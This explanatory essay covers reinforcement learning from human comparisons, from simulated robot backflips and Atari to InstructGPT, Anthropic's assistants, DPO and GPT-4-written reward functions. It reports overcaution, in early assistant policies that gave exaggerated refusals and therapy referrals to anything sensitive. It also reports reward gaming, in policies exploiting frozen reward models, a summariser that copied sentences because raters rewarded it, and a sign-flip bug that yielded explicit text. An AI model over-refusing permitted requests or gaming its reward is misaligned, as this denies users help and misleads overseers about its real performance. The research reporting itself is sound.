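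On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later.

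Human raters sometimes gave this kind of help themselves. For a four-legged robot called Ant, they were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and the resulting policy clearly beat those trained on the program's answers. In Enduro, a policy that drives at random hardly ever passes another car, so it can learn little from the game's score. Raters tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the policy trained on their comparisons beat one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

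Atari games were harder overall. The team collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games, and the policies improved substantially on most of them. Training on human answers usually worked about as well as training on the program's answers or slightly worse, and often matched training on 40 per cent fewer of the program's answers. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) reported that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

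The human results are weaker evidence than the program's because each comes from a single training run rather than an average of three or five. Members of the team also stood in for contractors on two of the robot tasks. Still, the results showed that the method was affordable. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game took about 25 dollars of computing and, at the US minimum wage, about 36 dollars of human time.

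### Why raters had to keep answering

Collecting all the comparisons before training would be much more convenient, since raters would not be needed during training. Christiano and colleagues tried this with comparisons from the program that knew the true reward, and the policies did poorly even though every answer was correct.

The clearest failure was in Pong, where a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball and loses one by missing it. With early comparisons only, training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The researchers attributed this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. An untrained policy loses points constantly and hardly ever wins one, so the early clips presumably gave plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little that scoring is good. A reward model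 that only penalised misses would give an endless rally the highest possible score.

A reward model can also be wrong about behaviour that appears in none of its comparisons. As the policy changes, it reaches situations unlike those in the early clips. If the reward model scores the new behaviour too highly, training pushes the policy further towards it. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike pointed out that neural networks are bad at indicating uncertainty and give confident answers even to inputs unlike anything in their training. Wiblin asked whether the system could detect that it was scoring unfamiliar behaviour. Leike thought this might be worth trying, but his team had not done so.

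A follow-up experiment showed that even a reward model from a successful run isn't safe to reuse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies on nine Atari games, using recordings of human play and up to 6,800 comparisons collected during training. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy wasn't significantly better in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, with its actual score collapsing while its predicted reward kept climbing.

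The policy that fired near spiders in Hero without killing them is an example of this failure. In ordinary play, a shot fired beside a spider nearly always hits it, so a reward model can predict points from the shot alone without losing accuracy. This shortcut becomes a problem only once a policy learns to fire and turn away. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said his team had repeatedly seen loopholes like this when they stopped giving feedback.

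The frozen models had learned from comparisons that covered a whole successful run, including its late stages, so a lack of data from skilled play can't be the full explanation. A reward model seems to be accurate mainly for the policies it was trained alongside. A new policy that learns differently can expose errors in the model that the first one didn't.

In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of the learned reward only when they had frozen the feedback, and concluded that continued human feedback was effective at preventing it. Even with continued feedback, they saw periods when the predicted reward rose while the true score fell, especially when some of the answers were wrong. They could see these episodes because the games have a score. The backflip has none, so a similar episode would only be discovered if a rater noticed something odd in the clips.

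The follow-up also found problems with human feedback. In games that require a lot of exploration, the rater favoured clips in which the policy seemed to be heading somewhere promising. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the policy repeated a fruitless movement because the reward model scored it well. Human feedback was clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Raters had rewarded progress in much the same way in Enduro, where it helped, so whether such hints help depends on the game.

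### The same flip from fewer comparisons

Raters can compare only what the policy actually does. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play almost never achieves anything, Ibarz and colleagues made no progress with comparisons alone. Hopper was easier because a robot that thrashes about will sometimes rotate backward. But many of the early comparisons were probably between two clumsy falls, and later researchers saved rating time by showing raters better behaviour.

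In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), Gandhi, Oates and colleagues gave the system a video of a backflip. Raters saw a 0.3-second piece of the video next to a piece of Hopper's movement and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. A network learned to predict these scores, and its predictions served as the reward. The researchers compared this method with the one from 2017, with 350 human judgements for each, 200 of them collected before training. They also trained a policy on a handwritten backflip reward.

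| Training signal | Human judgements | Backflips in 8 seconds | Score on the handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | none | 2 | 19,860 |
| Video and similarity scores | 350 | 2 | 3,365 |
| Comparisons, as in 2017 | 350 | 1 | 2,064 |

Gandhi and colleagues tested their own method against a rival, and the table shows only the best attempt from each. The demonstration video also came from a robot trained on the handwritten reward, so a method that copies the video has an advantage on that measure. The comparison still suggests that 350 judgements, only 150 of them made during training, are too few for the 2017 method to work well. It also shows that the formula's score is a poor guide even to the number of flips, since two policies that each completed two flips got scores that differed by a factor of almost six.

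*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) also uses human comparisons, but begins with a stage of exploration without human input. During this stage, the program rewards the policy for reaching positions and speeds far from those already recorded, which produces a wide range of movements. The first clips a rater sees are then varied enough to be worth comparing.

The other change was to reuse old experience. The 2017 algorithms learned from the policy's latest attempts and then discarded them. PEBBLE stores every attempt and recalculates all the rewards each time it updates the reward model. Otherwise, the policy would learn partly from outdated rewards that didn't reflect the raters' later answers. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the recalculation improved results significantly, and the exploration stage improved them further.

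With these changes, Hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons of one-second clips, down from 900 in 2017. Lee and colleagues also used 200 comparisons to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. They could train the same robot to wave a different leg or spin in the opposite direction, which shows that the raters' choices, and not exploration alone, shaped its behaviour.

The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 somewhat overstates the progress, because nobody has judged the two flips side by side. The researchers again did the rating themselves and presented the results as videos. On three standard walking and running tasks, where Lee and colleagues could measure performance, they still used between 400 and 1,400 comparisons. Fifty comparisons can also convey few fine distinctions, so much of the flip's form probably comes from the simulated robot's physics and the movements the policy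 happened to produce.

Another test in the same study is more relevant to concepts that are hard to define. A simulated two-legged robot, Walker, earned the maximum score on its standard handwritten reward by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs and looked much more natural. The reward's designers had presumably taken two-legged walking for granted, and raters could correct the omission as soon as they saw it.

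### Physical robots

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, but a physical one may break or hurt someone. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that comparisons collected during training have had limited use on real robots, partly because early exploration can expose people and hardware to unsafe behaviour, and partly because users have to stay available throughout training.

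The usual way to avoid the danger is to do all the learning in simulation and then copy the finished policy to a real robot. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, did this with a 220-gram drone. A rater compared 1.25-second clips of simulated flights by how well the drone performed a powerloop, a vertical circle in the air. The rater saw 1,064 pairs of clips and gave usable answers for 1,000 of them. Training and rating together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew repeated loops on the real drone without further training.

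Merk and colleagues used five reward models and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The policy gets a bonus for trying movements the models disagree about. This draws it towards the behaviour the models are most likely to misjudge, which would be reckless if the models were frozen. It makes more sense while a rater is still answering, because the uncertain movements appear in the next clips and the rater can resolve the disagreement. In tests where a program supplied the comparisons, the method reached 88 per cent of the score of a policy trained on a handwritten reward, compared with 55 per cent for a more standard version. Results varied a lot between the three training runs of each method.

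The handwritten reward for the loop gave points for speed around a circle and deducted points for leaving the plane of the circle and for jerky commands. The person who designed this reward was also the rater, but excluding ties, their choices agreed with it in only 60.7 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula fails to capture what observers value, such as smoothness and timing. That is probably part of the explanation, but the figure doesn't show how much of it. The rater did not judge the same pairs twice, so nobody knows how consistent those judgments were. The program also chose many of the pairs because its reward models disagreed about them, and such pairs may well be harder to judge than average.

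The real flights don't show that human comparisons taught the loop best either. Policies trained on the handwritten reward and on the program's comparisons also flew it on the real drone, and the study includes no blind test of which loop looked best. A second manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight, is more informative. The researchers taught it with human comparisons alone, without writing a reward function or changing any training settings, and the real drone flew it. This is the closest counterpart to the backflip on a physical machine, and as with the backflip, the evidence is a demonstration by the people who built the system.

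Four-legged robots have made the same move from simulation to the real world. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem of clips that raters can't tell apart. Clips from a single, gradually improving policy tend to look alike, so their program trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and has the rater compare movements from different policies. It also trains a second network on "can't tell" answers, which the 2017 system threw away, to predict which pairs a person will be able to judge, and favours those pairs. It needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods, and the researchers also ran the learned policies on a real robot.

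Other recent projects change who gives the feedback, or when. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had a language model instead of a person compare the movements of a simulated four-legged robot. *OHP-RL* (2026) describes a method for robot arms in which a person watches the training and steps in when necessary. Each intervention counts as a preference for what the person did over what the robot was about to do, so the feedback arrives when the robot needs it.

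Mistakes in a learned reward become more serious once a robot can touch people. As *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out, a person's preferences then affect how much force the robot applies, so a wrongly learned preference can be a safety problem. A rater watching clips cannot easily detect this kind of error. Merk and colleagues note that their rater could see the drone's path but not its energy use or exact rotation rates, and that the judgement depended on the camera angle.

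Kim, Lee and colleagues avoid risky exploration by working entirely from recorded movements. In their simulated tests, each user marks a small set of recordings as good or bad, the program groups users with similar tastes, and each group gets its own reward model and policy. No one corrects the reward models during training, and the same arrangement led to the endless rallies in Pong. Such failures are less likely here because the policy can't try new behaviour that the model overrates. However, a robot is also unlikely to learn a backflip unless the recordings already include something close to one.

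## Teaching a language model to be helpful

Unlike a robot, a language model starts with records of almost everything it might need to do, because it trains on a vast amount of human writing before any rater compares its answers. That writing includes countless questions that somebody answered well. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), but not to help the person typing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, which OpenAI had pretrained two years earlier. When asked in French for a short story about a frog travelling in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, which would be a plausible continuation on a web page of writing exercises.

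The policy is now the language model, and each token it writes is an action. The rater's work changes more. Raters judging Hopper watched two 1.5-second clips, but raters judging answers have to read a question and at least two replies, and may have to check facts.

Helpfulness is also a much broader concept. Backflips look much alike, but a helpful answer can be a poem, a list of baby names or an explanation of a computer program. Of the requests Ouyang and colleagues used for comparisons, 46 per cent were for generated text, 12 per cent were open questions and 11 per cent were for ideas.

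### From example answers to a trained policy

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the texts that users type in), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The later stages of training therefore started from a model that at least attempted to follow instructions.

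The contractors then ranked the model's answers to 33,000 prompts from best to worst, with four to nine answers per prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, all from reading one prompt once. Each answer appears in several pairs, and when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore processed all the pairs from one prompt at the same time.

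The reward model began as a copy of the imitation-trained language model. The researchers replaced its last layer, which chooses the next token, with one that outputs a number, then fitted the model to the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula and cross-entropy loss. This model could already process language, whereas Hopper's reward model had to learn what its inputs meant from a few hundred comparisons.

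In the last stage, the policy answered another 31,000 prompts with no input from raters. The reward model scored each answer, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small, adjusted the policy to raise the score. This training made the policy worse at some standard tests, such as translation and reading comprehension. The researchers reversed much of this decline by mixing in more of the original pretraining.

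Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when comparisons work better than imitation, which is simpler. They trained models either to imitate good examples or to score the better of two examples higher, then measured how well each model could tell good from bad. Comparisons did much better than imitation where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference where there were only two possibilities, such as whether a program passes its tests. Helpfulness also comes in degrees, so comparisons should suit it better than imitation.

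### The penalty for drifting

A language model can produce text that scores highly with the reward model but means nothing to a reader. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories cheerfully, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward. With nothing to prevent this problem, the model wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

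To avoid such results, they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If x is the prompt and y the answer, the policy trains on:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives this answer, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

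Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model gives a sensible answer 2.0 and a string of cheerful gibberish 3.0. Training has made the sensible answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3 and the final reward is 1.7. The starting model would almost never have written the gibberish, and the current policy is ten billion times as likely to write it. The natural logarithm of ten billion is about 23.0, so the penalty is 2.3 and the final reward is 0.7.

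The average of the logarithm in the formula over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if training has changed nothing. In the cheerful-story experiments that used human comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence at 10. At that divergence, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model, so the penalty still allows large changes.

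The penalty keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model has learned to predict raters' choices, and it discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time. In the story task, raters judged only the mood, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A programming error showed how much the penalty mattered. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the model learned to write whatever raters liked least. Raters had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text heavily, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

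In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of weakening the penalty. They trained policies with different values of β and asked raters to compare the policies' summaries with ones that people had written. With a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but raters liked the summaries less and less, until higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

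Not all later researchers relied so heavily on the penalty. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The underlying problem remained, though. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores until it had been trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other did.

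### Direct preference optimisation

The penalty has a useful mathematical consequence. For any reward r, the policy that does best after the penalty is:

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The best policy is the starting model with its answers reweighted by their rewards. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and one has a reward 1 higher, that answer ends up with a probability of 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.99995 when β is 0.1.

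*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this formula in reverse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β ln( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

An answer's reward is therefore β times the logarithm of how much more likely the best policy makes it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so the term cancels. The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B becomes:

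P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (L_A − L_B)))

L_A is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of A to the starting model's, and L_B is the same quantity for B. The language model can then be trained directly on the comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. This requires no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

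Before training, L_A and L_B are both zero, so the predicted chance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then L_A − L_B is 1.39, the predicted chance rises to 0.535 and the loss falls to 0.626. For the predicted chance to reach 0.731, training would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 22,000. A small β therefore allows large departures from the starting model, as it does in the penalty.

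*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that the method performed at least as well as existing methods, with almost no adjustment of settings. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents avoiding the reward model as an advantage in itself, since a reliable one is hard to train and a poor one can badly affect the policy.

A policy trained without a reward model must still generalise from a limited set of comparisons. In the method's basic form, the policy trains on a fixed collection of pairs and never receives a score for anything new it writes. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well such a policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward, and whether a slight decline in performance late in training was a form of overoptimisation. Policies trained only on early comparisons did badly in the 2017 experiments, which gives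 some reason for concern.

### A summariser that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues were among the first to apply the 2017 method to a large pretrained language model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In their first tasks, which were about style, raters read a book excerpt and chose which of four continuations was the most "positive and happy" or, in a separate task, the most "vividly descriptive".

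After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model beat the starting model in 88 per cent of contests on mood and 86 per cent on description. It also beat a model trained with the automatic sentiment classifier in 77 per cent of contests. Using 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 did not improve the results.

Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of posts from the website Reddit and 84 per cent of news articles. The researchers described these results as worrying and found that the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Raters preferred an even cruder program, which returned the opening three sentences, to the trained model for 55 per cent of posts and 60 per cent of articles.

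The model copied selectively. Its summaries repeated the first three words of a Reddit post 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent of the time when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The untrained model also skipped greetings, so this skill may not have come from the raters.

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations for the copying. First, the instructions told raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model, the copying model had made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, while the starting model had done so in six of each. Second, raters could work faster by checking whether a sentence appeared in the source than by judging the whole summary. The model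 had therefore learned to produce what raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers meant by a good summary.

Ziegler and colleagues also blamed the way they had collected the comparisons. As in the robot experiments, raters judged the newest behaviour throughout training. This helped with summaries, where the resulting model beat one trained only on early comparisons about two thirds of the time, but it made no difference for style. Collecting comparisons this way also required data collection, reward modelling and policy training to run at the same time without a fault, and left little time to notice poor ratings. The researchers recommended working in batches instead, by collecting comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy, and then collecting more comparisons of the new policy's outputs.

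Stiennon and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, followed this advice. They also worked much more closely with the raters, giving them detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. The raters judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The best model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65 per cent of the time after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model trained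 on news summaries, although the comparisons used to train it covered only Reddit posts.

This is much better evidence that comparisons can teach a model to summarise well than the 2019 result was, because the researchers checked for copying and length. It does not show that comparisons are the cheapest method, because the project took thousands of hours of rating and the researchers could not afford to spend as much on careful human-written summaries for a model to imitate.

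### How much to tell the raters

Researchers must decide how far to explain "helpful" to raters, because nothing limits its meaning the way a source text limits what counts as a good summary. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, had proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and they wrote short notes on each word. A helpful assistant, for example, attempts the task concisely, asks for details when it needs them and suggests a better approach when a request is ill-informed. They chose the three words partly for being easy to remember, and called all of them at least somewhat subjective.

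Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, largely let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". At each turn of a conversation, the rater saw two replies, picked the more helpful one and continued from there. The researchers hoped that a dataset reflecting varied opinions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They chose raters who wrote well and held interesting conversations, and did not select them for agreeing with the researchers.

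The raters did get some advice on what counts as helpful. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, and that it should be polite. The instructions also included worked examples. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. The researchers approved of an answer that recommended introducing them slowly and seeing a vet about serious problems, but rejected one in which the assistant passed on tips from its son Cody, because an AI has no son. They also discussed difficult cases with their regular raters in a chat channel.

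Ouyang and colleagues guided their raters more closely. They selected contractors with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions. When aims conflicted, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers said those two aims were what they really cared about.

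Both approaches produced models that people liked. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences. Raters also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Anthropic's raters preferred its assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, although the researchers warned against drawing strong conclusions from this.

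These studies didn't compare the two approaches directly. The models, prompts and raters all differed, so we can't tell from the win rates which amount of guidance is better. The mistakes are more informative. Ziegler and colleagues forgot to mention copying, and their model copied. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward humility, and suspected this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

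Clear instructions did not always work either. Bai and colleagues warned raters about invented web addresses, yet raters often preferred answers containing addresses that led nowhere. Raters who are told about a fault still have to take the time to look for it.

The amount of guidance raters receive also determines whose concept of "helpful" the model learns. With little guidance, it learns a mixture of what a small group of raters understand by the word, while detailed guidance adds the researchers' own understanding, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged. Written guidance leaves things out, as a hand-written reward function does, but a human reader can fill in some of the gaps. A moderate amount of guidance is therefore attractive, provided that researchers keep reading the model's answers to find what the instructions left out.

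### When helpful and harmless conflict

A user who asks for help planning a bank robbery cannot get an answer that is both helpful and harmless. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for the two qualities. For helpfulness, raters asked the model for advice or gave it a task. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so that they could explore its weaknesses as the conversation went on. The initial dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, and later rounds added mostly helpfulness data.

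A reward model trained only on comparisons for helpfulness, or only on those for harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other kind, so a model trained to recognise helpful answers usually gave the higher score to the more harmful one. Training on a mix of the two let a single reward model learn both, and larger models did this better. When the researchers increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, the accuracy of their smallest reward model on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent for the largest. They suggested that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

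The conflict returned when the policy trained on the combined reward. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn because the policy only has to detect a suspicious request and say that it can't answer, whereas being helpful requires a different answer every time. These policies therefore took harmlessness too far while they still had much to learn about helpfulness.

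The data made this worse because raters kept choosing the more harmful reply, so conversations deteriorated. The reward model's training comparisons showed what to avoid, but included hardly any examples of a really good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the language model to respond somewhat like a hostage negotiator, explaining the problem and perhaps talking the person out of it.

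Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which they called a partial solution. They recommended having raters choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. They also tested a filter that flags requests unlike those in the helpfulness data. Given ten harmful examples, it ranked a harmful request as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 94 per cent of the time. A filter like this could handle some refusals, so the model would have less to learn from the reward.

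InstructGPT erred in the opposite direction. Raters had put the user's wishes first during training, so the model usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic output than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues said this compliance was perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* separated the two qualities further. It kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's judgements for harmlessness. This avoids having people provoke harmful replies and then rank them, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, because comparisons of each quality on its own don't show how to weigh one against the other.

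### Selecting a concept or building one

Hopper's policy began by twitching, so training had to build the backflip from nothing. A pretrained language model may already have a concept of a competent, polite assistant, learned from human writing. Comparisons may then only have to select that assistant over the many other kinds of writer the model can imitate. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or focuses the model on behaviour it already has, and called the question subtle and "perhaps ill-defined".

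The formula for the best policy does not settle the matter in favour of selection. It only reweights the starting model's answers, but the reweighting can be drastic. Suppose the starting model gives one answer in a thousand of a certain kind, and the reward for that kind is 1 higher than for the rest. The share of such answers rises to about 0.3 per cent with β at 1, and to 96 per cent with β at 0.1. A language model gives almost every string of words some probability, so if any reweighting counts as selection, even an entirely new skill would count.

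Askell and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's question, each showing a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. This made the model behave like an assistant without any human comparisons or further training. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. It must have learned this in pretraining, presumably as part of learning what such an assistant is like.

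InstructGPT provides similar evidence. At least 96 per cent of its training data was in English and very little involved computer code, but it could answer questions about programs and follow instructions in other languages. It sometimes replied to those instructions in English. These abilities would be less expected if comparisons had built the concept of following instructions from English examples alone. The researchers showed these abilities with selected prompts and did not measure how often the model succeeded.

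The amount of training needed also supports this conclusion. The main InstructGPT training run took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. In the story tasks, 5,000 choices worked as well as 20,000, as expected if the model had already learned what a cheerful sentence was. When Bai and colleagues applied their training to models specialised in programming, the larger ones got better at it, but giving the original model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

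Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected if the policy stays close to its starting point, because a small change in the policy raises the reward in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to the square of its size. They cautiously suggested using this pattern to identify the stage in which training only focuses existing behaviour. But a new skill might also emerge through many small changes, so the pattern can't rule that out.

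Some results fit the selection reading less well. Raters preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, so the prompt did not bring out everything that training did. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for that prompt, though, and a longer search might have found a better one. In the work on summaries, the reward model's accuracy rose by about 1.1 per cent with every doubling of the data from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000. Before training on comparisons, the model had apparently learned what a cheerful sentence is, but not the researchers' exact standard for a summary.

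Human writing could also hardly have taught the model what it can and can't do. Askell and colleagues pointed out that an assistant should be honest about its own abilities, and that imitating an honest human expert isn't enough. A language model without internet access can't truthfully offer to book a flight or ask a colleague, but it learned from text written mostly by people who could. Anthropic's instructions to raters dealt with this at length, which suggests that the model kept getting it wrong.

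On balance, the evidence favours the view that comparisons select the general manner of a helpful assistant from what the pretrained model has already learned, and add finer standards and some facts about the assistant's own situation. This explains why a few tens of thousands of rankings were enough for a concept as broad as helpfulness. It is only partly reassuring, because a pretrained model has many concepts and comparisons can select the wrong one. For example, GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences before anyone rated its summaries, and the raters' choices made copying its main method.

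### Human comparisons in current training

Researchers still use the tasks from these early studies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) tested a new training algorithm on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, using a language model with about a billion parameters. It varied the strength of the drift penalty to see how much reward the policy could gain at a given divergence, a trade-off Ziegler and colleagues had studied six years earlier.

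Such experiments use small models and public data, so they reveal little about how companies train their products. Almost all developers still train on the "chosen" and "rejected" pairs that Lambert describes. But either a person or a model can make those choices, so the format doesn't show what share of the training relies on human comparisons.

Any estimate of that share would depend heavily on what it counted. Even in 2022, raters never saw most of the answers on which InstructGPT trained, because the reward model scored them. The whole procedure also used little computing compared with pretraining. Yet raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size, so a small share of the training can have a large effect on how a model behaves.

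## Replacing human raters with models and written criteria

Training Hopper to do a backflip took 900 human comparisons because nothing else in the system contained any information about backflips. A language model is trained on a large share of human writing, which mentions backflips many times and describes people doing them. Developers can therefore ask a model to judge the examples instead of asking people, or have someone (often a model) write down the criteria. Both alternatives are much cheaper than human comparisons, which are also slow to collect. But human comparisons come from the people whose concept is being taught, and the alternatives work only if the model's concept is close enough to theirs.

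### Reward functions written by language models

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the instruction "Control the Hopper to back flip" and a short Python outline of the simulation. The outline listed the robot's parts and the positions, angles and speeds that a reward function could use. GPT-4 wrote a reward function, and the researchers used it to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They watched 100 attempts by the finished policy and agreed that all 100 were backflips. They reported no human corrections to the code.

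In ordinary notation, GPT-4's reward reads:

reward = |F| + V − P

F is how fast the foot's hinge turns. V is the torso's forward speed, which is negative and multiplied by ten when the robot moves backward. P is a penalty of 100 if the torso is below 1.25 metres or the thigh or leg hinge is at a negative angle, plus 50 if the torso is hardly moving horizontally or the foot's hinge is hardly turning.

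Suppose no penalty applies, the foot's hinge is turning at 5 radians per second and the torso is moving forward at 1 metre per second. The reward is 5 + 1 = 6, and it is still 6 if the hinge turns the other way. If the robot moves backward at 1 metre per second instead, the reward falls to 5 − 10 = −5.

GPT-4's formula is an odd description of a backflip, because no term measures whether the torso rotates or in which direction. A comment in the code equates turning the foot's hinge with flipping, but a robot could turn that hinge by wiggling its foot. OpenAI's 2017 formula gave a small bonus for sliding backward and GPT-4's penalises it heavily, yet both produced flips, so much of the flip presumably came from Hopper's body and the way it trained. GPT-4's formula would be little help in picking out the backflips in a set of clips.

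Still, one sentence is now enough to get a robot to backflip, which took Christiano and colleagues 900 comparisons. The claim that a backflip cannot be written down is therefore false if it means that nobody can make a robot flip by writing. The sentence was enough because GPT-4 had already learned something about backflips and reward functions from human writing. That writing may have included OpenAI's own formula, which had been online for six years, though GPT-4's version hardly resembles it.

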